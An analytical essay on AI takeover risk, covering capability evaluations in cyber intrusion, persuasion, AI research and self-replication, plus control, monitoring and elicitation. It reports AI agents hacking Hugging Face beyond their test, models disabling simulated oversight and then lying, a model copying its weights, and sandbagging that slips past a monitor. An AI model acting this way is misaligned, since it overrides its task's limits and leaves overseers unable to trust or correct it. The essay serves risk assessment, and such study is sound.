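Some mistakes on easy problems still matter, because they may show how a model handles anything unfamiliar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues this in *Math is hard*, using multiplication as his example. Researchers had trained MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT. Marcus points out that a pocket calculator would have scored 100%. MathGLM's accuracy also fell as the numbers became longer.

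He concludes that the model generalised by similarity, doing well on problems close to its training examples without ever learning a procedure that works for every number. He thinks this is why we should never trust language models by themselves, although combining them with other kinds of software may well work. The essay is about reliability and does not argue that takeover is impossible.

Marcus was probably too pessimistic about multiplication, since Bai and colleagues later got a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers accurately by changing its training. But his broader concern fits the Alice problem, where models solved one version and failed others that differed only in which small numbers they used.

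Weak generalisation could be a serious handicap in a takeover, which would have no close precedent in the training data. People would also try to stop the takeover, and they could look for situations that the system handles badly. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. In 2022, the Go program KataGo was one of the world's best players. Then researchers found a predictable series of moves that made it blunder in ways that even an amateur wouldn't. Two years later, engineers still couldn't make it robust against such attacks.

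A system that was superhuman at outmanoeuvring people might have a similar blind spot. But its opponents would have to find it in time, and they might not get many chances to look. KataGo was still extremely good against players who didn't know about its weakness.

An error in a long multiplication with reasoning off is weak evidence of this deeper problem, because most people would also make mistakes if they had to answer at once. If a failure persists with reasoning and tools, and comes back whenever the details of the problem change, it casts more doubt on the system's general competence and is more reassuring about takeover.

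### The argument from a brilliant result

The opposite argument has the same problems. If a system is certain to meet one of the five requirements, instead of having a probability of 0.9, the overall probability rises only from 0.59 to 0.66. If another requirement has a probability of only 0.1 and nothing can substitute for it, the overall probability stays at about 0.07 despite the improvement.

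A brilliant result also doesn't guarantee other abilities. The online magazine The Argument notes that models can now solve historic mathematics problems but still have trouble counting the n's in the days of the week. Inferring general superiority from the mathematics, or general stupidity from the counting, assumes that abilities go together in models the way they do in people.

A machine can be superhuman at something dangerous without being close to taking over. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, describe such a case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which test software with large numbers of unusual inputs, have found security flaws on a scale that people can't match. Anyone can download them, and attackers could use them, but the tools became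 core to the work of defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing.

This example shows that one superhuman skill is not enough to take over, but it may be too reassuring about language models. Unlike a fuzzer, a language model that found the same flaw might also be able to read a company's documents and write a convincing email, so it could use those abilities along with the flaw.

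Successes are also better evidence of what a model can do than failures are. If a model solves a new problem without people doing the difficult part, it was able to solve that problem in that configuration. If it fails, it might have succeeded with another attempt, a better prompt or more reasoning. Some successes are also much closer than others to what a takeover might require. Morris and colleagues suggest that great strength in programming and AI research could point towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. That process could eventually remove the earlier systems' weaknesses.

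Even success on a relevant test may not carry over to practical use. Narayanan emphasises in the slides *AI as Normal Technology* that there is a big gap between models and products, and that we can't tell from evaluating a model whether products based on it are useful.

Coey observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice tends to match their overall view of AI. But a sceptic could make a stronger case by considering AI at its best and arguing that it still wouldn't have much impact.

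### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to taking that approach. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but only gradually, even if its capabilities improve rapidly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that interest in their views surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They wrote that a poor release shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their position, nor should a breakthrough make anyone more sceptical of it.

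Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability and power, as a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains. Kalish describes the disagreement in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful, so they concentrate on controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that capability automatically leads to power. They think many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, in institutions and rules outside the system, which it can't change by improving its own design.

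On this view, a model's skill at arithmetic hardly matters. Even a model that got every sum right would have no access to money, weapons or infrastructure unless people gave it access or it found a way to get it.

AI as Normal Technology bases its case for safety mainly on control, meaning that people can limit and monitor a system even if its goals don't match theirs. The paper says that control doesn't seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. It also acknowledges that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

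The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, disputes several of these claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI would spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that controlling AI systems is enough without making their goals match what people want.

Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard against attack than against job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that attackers can cause harm without the slow organisational change that companies go through. To counter misuse, they propose resilience, including better security for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. An AI system acting against its operators would resemble an attacker more than a company adopting new software, so if it escaped control, slow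 adoption would offer little protection and much would depend on how resilient society already was.

### Today's mistakes and tomorrow's systems

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic, but they acknowledge that current systems make foolish mistakes. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops in a simple Pokémon game, and how models struggled with clocks and calendars that most ten-year-olds can read. Models also failed easy variations of a well-known riddle about a doctor because they kept giving the trick answer to the original.

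They call this a "shallowness" in the systems of mid-to-late 2025, but also note that AI could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They conclude that human strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to which tasks will be easy or hard for AI. They say they don't expect ChatGPT to kill anyone tomorrow, but they are concerned because the field is making progress and it isn't clear how long the shallowness will last.

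Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim is about future systems, so Margolis's grass calculation doesn't count against it unless the mistake reflects a limitation that later systems will share. But not knowing how long a weakness will last is no evidence that it will disappear soon. Some well-known weaknesses have disappeared in little more than a year, while others have lasted through several generations of models. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments to show that a system without these weaknesses would be able and inclined to take over.

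### Accidents and loss of control

A system doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems, and its weaknesses can themselves be dangerous. In 2023, Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he was worried about "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and has extensive access to the world. He wasn't immediately worried about superintelligent machines beyond our control.

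Marcus told the Taipei Times (2023) that, for now, he wasn't very concerned about extinction, because the scenarios were not concrete enough. He was more concerned that we were building systems without very good control over them. Unreliable arithmetic fits that concern. A model that gets calculations wrong could do harm in a hospital or a bank because it is too weak for the job people have given it.

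Morris and colleagues argue that uneven abilities could raise some risks and lower others. They describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman abilities in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to operate safely. It might pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences, which could raise the risk of accidents and misuse. But a very uneven system might be unable to carry out complex plans across several fields without people's help. They suggest that this dependence and the closer oversight it would probably bring arguably make autonomous loss of control less likely than with a system whose abilities are more even.

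This hypothesis is plausible, and Morris and colleagues call for research to test it. Much depends on where the weaknesses are. A system that can't count letters is uneven but may not need people for anything important, whereas one that can't keep to a plan for more than a day depends on them much more.

The benefit also depends on people knowing about the weaknesses. Morris and colleagues warn that users may see a system's greatest strengths, overestimate what it can do on other tasks and trust it too much. If they do, oversight could be weakest where the system is least reliable.

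Morris and colleagues also recommend watching a model's capability floor as well as its peaks. They argue that catastrophic acts such as planning a biological attack usually require a combination of reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge rather than one narrow skill. A higher and more even floor could therefore be a sign that a model is becoming able to carry out such acts, even if its best scores have not changed.

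## What a takeover would require, and what systems can do now

According to arguments that AI could take over, it would need to work alone for long periods, break into computer systems, persuade people, do AI research, and get hold of money and computing power while resisting attempts to switch it off. Arithmetic is not among these abilities. By December 2026, the best models could outdo human experts at persuasion in text and break into a well-secured simulated network without help. Nobody had shown a system combining such abilities for months against people who were trying to stop it. The tests also measure what a system can do when told to, not what it would try to do unprompted.

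### Three lists of abilities

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for takeover risk into premises and gives each a probability. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. His premises are that such systems will become possible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, that safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use, that some will seek power in unintended ways, and that this will permanently disempower humanity, which would be a catastrophe. In 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5% that all this would happen by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

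Carlsmith's condition on ability covers only some tasks. A system could meet it and still do long multiplication, or most other tasks, badly.

He also lists ways such a system might gain power, partly to show that each has limits. Success at hacking depends on the defences in place at the time. Developing new technology may require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide.

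*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

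| Ability | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | Agentic planning | Long-horizon planning | Agentic capabilities |
| Cyber operations | Hacking | Cyber-offense | Only in the text, as a way to resist shutdown |
| Persuasion | Social influence; use of human labour | Persuasion and manipulation; political strategy | Persuasion; theory of mind |
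| AI research | Capability enhancement | AI development | Only in the text, as something that could speed up the risk |
| Acquiring resources and persisting | Money; computing power | Self-proliferation | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Concealment | Secrecy | Deception; situational awareness | Deception; situational awareness; oversight evasion |
| Weapons | Destructive capacity | Weapons acquisition | – |

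The lists differ because they serve different purposes. Shevlane and colleagues also cover deliberate misuse by people, so weapons matter to them even if no AI system escapes control. Bengio and colleagues focus on whether people could keep a system under control, so three of their seven entries concern concealment. Carlsmith includes weapons but thinks a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services.

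All three works include the abilities in the first five rows in some form, and researchers have tested each ability. Concealment also matters, but it has more to do with whether anyone would notice a system's intentions. None of the works claims that a system must have all the listed abilities. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, hired workers or other AI systems could supply some of them. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on which combination or level would be enough.

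### Evidence for and against each ability

Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests leading models. The table gives the strongest result for each ability beside the most important sign of weakness.

| Ability | Strongest evidence | Evidence of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more | Claude Opus 4.5's limit was 4 h 49 min for 50% success but only 27 min for 80% |
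| Cyber operations | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts | Nobody was defending the network during the attack |
| Persuasion | AI changed opinions more than elite debaters did, and raised over three times as much for charity as professional canvassers | Months later, the effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 |
| AI research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, by the company's own measure | In two outside case studies, the original researchers rejected the results that AI agents produced |
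| Acquiring resources and persisting | Two models passed over 60% of simplified self-replication tests in 2025 | They did badly on the later steps and were unlikely to succeed in real conditions |

### Long autonomous work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Redwood Research's study of models without written reasoning uses the same kind of measure. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results.

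On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, was only 27 minutes. If h is the 50% horizon, a curve of this type gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b determines how quickly success falls with length. The two horizons together imply that b is about 0.58. The model would then succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks, and would reach 90% only on tasks of about seven minutes. For 99% success the curve gives about seven seconds, although it can't be trusted so far from its middle.

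The gap between the two horizons is wider than a steady trickle of mistakes would produce. If the model had the same small risk of failing in every minute of work, and a 50% chance of getting through 289 minutes, it would have an 80% chance of getting through 93 minutes. The actual 27 minutes suggests that the model can't do some fairly short tasks but can do some much longer ones, as one would expect from an uneven profile. (Tasks that took people an unusually long or short time would also widen the gap.)

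Newer models have much longer time horizons at the 50% success level. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who gets bad code from a model can throw it away and ask again, so 50% success may be good enough. A system secretly gathering power might not get another chance if someone noticed a failed attempt, so it would need a success rate of 80% or higher.

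A takeover would also probably take far longer than 16 hours. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. The newest cyber results show this has become less true, at least when a system has one clear goal.

### Cyber operations

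In April 2026, AISI published results from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

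That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then built a much harder one called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers did not plant a route for attackers to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

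Two OpenAI models had done so by 1 December 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared. The times and costs in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
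| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses about how the network worked, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. The result is evidence, at least in this field, against the argument by Marcus and others that language models perform badly on anything that differs from their training examples.

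The sudden change from 0% to 100% success also shows how quickly a weakness can disappear. In 2025, AISI's models still had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in another simulated network.

#### What the simulation left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system to respond to the intrusion. A model could therefore spend 40 hours on failed attempts without anyone locking it out. The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation for judging takeover risk, because people would be looking for the attacker during a takeover.

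A setup mistake also made the network easier than AISI had intended, by letting the models reach protected parts without first breaking into the outer computers. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most organisations, the imaginary company had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, so it is hard to say how the result would apply to a typical business.

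The results may also understate what these systems can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes them as "a floor, not a ceiling", and better supporting software or a larger budget could improve them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. But he cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

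### Persuasion

AI models were more persuasive than every group of people they competed against in the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

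The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. In another experiment, the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and debaters who had practised against it did exactly as well as it did.

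Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether participants felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for this charity.

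These effects mostly faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

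Takeover arguments usually depend on a different kind of persuasion. Shevlane and colleagues describe convincing people to do unethical things they would not otherwise do, and Carlsmith mentions getting people to work for the system through payment, promises, deception or threats. Shifting an opinion on policy, or getting a stranger to give up a few pence of a bonus, is much easier than getting an engineer to disable a security system. The participants were also paid to stay in the conversation, whereas an engineer could walk away or ask a colleague.

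A short-lived effect might still be enough if the system needed only one decision, such as a reviewer's approval. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI systems could try to influence the people who audit them. A system whose advantage comes from speed and volume could also easily use it on many people at once, if it could reach them.

### AI research

Skill at AI research matters in these arguments mainly because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, but Carlsmith warns against assuming this would happen quickly. Better systems may also require computing power, data and a lot of trial and error, and a feedback loop can gradually stop.

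In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. Anthropic knows its own work better than any outsider does, but the figure depends on what the company counts as "leading", and outsiders can't easily check it.

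*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an outside test of research ability. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly on the one paper the researchers tried it on.

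Both findings could be accurate. Much of the work in an AI company is engineering, with a clear goal and a program that either runs or doesn't, and the agents in the case studies managed that kind of work. They failed at judging whether a result was sound and worth having. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens, and the original authors may have been harder to satisfy than other experts would be. But if the difference is real, AI could greatly speed up research while people still had to decide what to work on and what to believe.

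Older tests show the same progress in engineering. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40%.

### Acquiring resources and persisting

A system that people could easily switch off would be unlikely to keep power. Shevlane and colleagues describe a possible escape in which the system gets out of the environment it runs in, earns money, and uses it to rent computers and run more copies of itself. Carlsmith notes that a system with copies on an unknown number of machines could be very hard to eradicate.

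AISI has 20 tests for separate parts of this process, such as passing the identity checks that banks require or renting computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and much worse at copying themselves onto new computers and staying there.

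The tests simplify what a system would have to do in the real world, where it would also have to complete the steps in order and without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 13% of the time. AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

A model can also score well on average but fail at a step that the whole task depends on. Bengio and colleagues report that models mostly did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server when it had the chance.

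The evidence for this ability is the oldest of the five. The replication scores are from 2025 and predate the models that broke into Zero Energy. Staying on a computer against its owner's wishes is partly a cyber skill, so newer models would probably do better on the later steps. Making money honestly seems to depend on other skills, such as judgement. When Claude ran a shop in 2025, it had plenty of chances to earn money but missed several through poor judgement.

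### From real harm to takeover

Systems with uneven abilities can already do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its systems were not part of the test. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the break-in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

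The intrusion was still far from a takeover. Hugging Face disclosed it within days, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them. The agents did not gain lasting control over anything society depends on, and nothing suggests they were trying to. They showed that they could break into a real company and work together in large numbers, but not that they could keep what they gained once people knew about it, which Carlsmith treats as a separate and difficult step.

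How much harm an AI system can do also depends on where people deploy it. Bengio and colleagues name three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can create new cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. People can therefore reduce the danger from a strong model by restricting its access, though competition may push companies to grant more.

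In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated this judgement in August 2026, but it cited their work, so it is not independent confirmation. Both statements came before the Zero Energy results.

Those results weaken part of the case behind the February judgement, because models can now carry out long and difficult attacks without help. They do less to weaken Bengio and colleagues' other argument, that loss of control would require a system to use several of these abilities together, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. Each test above measures only one ability, and most take hours.

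None of the tests includes a determined opponent throughout that time either. Carlsmith points out that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own ability. Defenders will have AI too, and they may have much better ways to detect a takeover attempt by the time any system could make one. He expects serious failures short of a catastrophe to lead to recalls, new laws and safer practices, though he is not certain these would be enough.

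### Ability and inclination

A system that could take over would not necessarily try. The GPT-6 models attacked Zero Energy because AISI gave them that goal and removed their safeguards. The models in the persuasion experiments were told to persuade. None of these scores shows that a system would do such things unprompted.

Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model is capable of extreme harm and whether it is inclined to cause it. As a precaution, they also propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone will misuse it or that its goals will turn out to be wrong. Under this rule, high scores on capability tests are a reason for stronger precautions even if the model has never misbehaved.

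The main argument that capable systems would seek power is that power is useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith argues that a system that plans well and understands its situation could therefore have a reason to gain and keep power, even if it is not hostile. The argument applies only if the system pursues objectives over a long enough period and nothing in its training prevents it from seeking power. People could also supply the motive by instructing a system to undermine human control.

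Evidence about what today's systems are inclined to do is mixed. In its tests up to 2025, AISI found no models that spontaneously tried to copy themselves, or that deliberately did badly on a test without being told to. But in laboratory studies that Bengio and colleagues describe, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

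Since then, agents have gone beyond their instructions outside the laboratory. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI acknowledges that during one of its cyber evaluations, agents took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations as a result, and describes the incident as one of several in the field. Such cases show that agents will sometimes cross boundaries to pursue a goal someone gave them, which is worrying but is not the same as wanting power over society.

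A decline in such incidents would be more reassuring, but Carlsmith gives a reason to be careful with that evidence. A more capable system is better at predicting which actions people will detect and stop, so it might behave well while observed, whether or not developers have corrected its underlying goals.

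## Which settings and scores a risk assessment should use

A risk assessment should use the strongest configuration that a user, or the system itself, could obtain, and report results from ordinary settings separately. Evaluators should also state what software surrounded the model, how they scored refusals and cheating, and how the model did on its weakest relevant tasks. All of these choices affected published results in 2026, sometimes enough to change the conclusion.

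### What an inability argument must establish

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it can't do something that a serious harm would require. The evidence for it is failed tests, so it depends on elicitation, which is how evaluators try to get a model's best performance. GPT-5's low score on long multiplications at minimal reasoning effort doesn't show that it couldn't multiply, since it got nearly all of them right at high reasoning effort.

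To make a convincing inability argument, assessors must show that the harm requires the missing ability and that no tool or helper could supply it. They must also show that the model failed repeatedly in the strongest configuration anyone could plausibly obtain, while trying to succeed, and by enough that a better prompt or a larger budget probably wouldn't close the gap.

Developers publish many of their tests in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its dangerous-capability results as a "lower bound", because more training, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out more capability. A lower bound is enough to establish that a model can do something, but arguing that it can't requires an upper bound, which is much harder to obtain.

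Refusals can make a model look less able than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 right answers. OpenAI then counted refusals as right answers, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested pre-release versions of Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Under that rule, Astra would have scored about 38 out of 44, or 86%, on OpenAI's test. Either adjustment moves Astra from below the expert baseline to above it.

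A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. The monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had deliberately missed. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

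Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging and refusals by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. He doubts that such checks are reliable, because they depend on models revealing their intentions in their visible reasoning.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses an inability argument as part of its case that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The case begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then adds claims about their goals and the safeguards around them. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low rather than very low,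 because incidents during cyber evaluations made it less certain.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model lacks the capabilities relevant to novel biological and chemical weapons, partly because several weaknesses still limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to have similar problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which 32 people worked with the model on two scientific scenarios. Of these, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report they produced scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

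These weaknesses are better evidence of inability than bad arithmetic is, because they persisted even when skilled people worked with the model.

### What developers disclose about their settings

OpenAI gives many of the settings for its cyber tests. Its experts ran Astra at "Ultra" reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task), and asked it to break into a widely used browser. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and needed another 12 hours for the official release. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in browser software, it scored 100% even at the lowest effort tested, though it may have seen some of those flaws in training.

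Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra had no access to the public internet in those tests. The targets also differed from OpenAI's, so we can't attribute the different outcomes to the settings. Still, OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into hardened software, and a reader who saw only Irregular's result might have concluded that it couldn't.

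Other disclosures are less complete. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two Stanford researchers found barely any details in Astra's card about an internal test for false claims, not even the number of questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave a limit of 1 million tokens for one evaluation, but a correction six days later changed this to an unlimited budget. A failure on that evaluation would mean something quite different under each budget.

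Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Google's approach only in general terms. Google combines automated tests with specialists who try to get around Gemini's safeguards, and it assesses advanced capabilities separately. A reader would also need to know the reasoning setting, token budget and tools to interpret a failure in one of those capability assessments.

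Budgets matter because more attempts or more tokens usually bring more success. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack exercises at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. For another set of exercises, OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of tokens Astra wrote. A curve like this shows whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

#### Why the reasoning-off score still matters

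Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, so a model that can do more without writing anything is harder to monitor. AISI tested Astra on mathematics problems that it had to solve in a single forward pass. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar time horizon, probably between 15 and 40 minutes, on the tasks from Redwood Research's earlier study. The earlier trend had pointed to only about seven minutes by 2028. The estimates on both task sets are uncertain because Astra may have seen some of AISI's problems before and scored close to the maximum on Redwood's tasks.

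The strongest setting for one ability may not be the most worrying for another. OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage and found that, at low effort, it was better at evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that extended reasoning raised the success rate of prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) against Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7% in one benchmark. Anthropic's other tests of prompt injection did not reproduce this effect.

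### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, shows how much the harness can matter. The player must work out each game's rules and goal without instructions, which people can do for every game.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

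| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Even at "none", Astra did not have to give the whole solution at once, because a game lasts many turns. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than at none, and the maximum setting was the cheapest.

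The right score depends on the question. To compare models, evaluators need to run each one in the same harness, which gives 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. For judging what Astra can do, 99.9% is the better figure because any developer can use the features behind it, so an inability argument based on 62.7% would have been wrong from the start.

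ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

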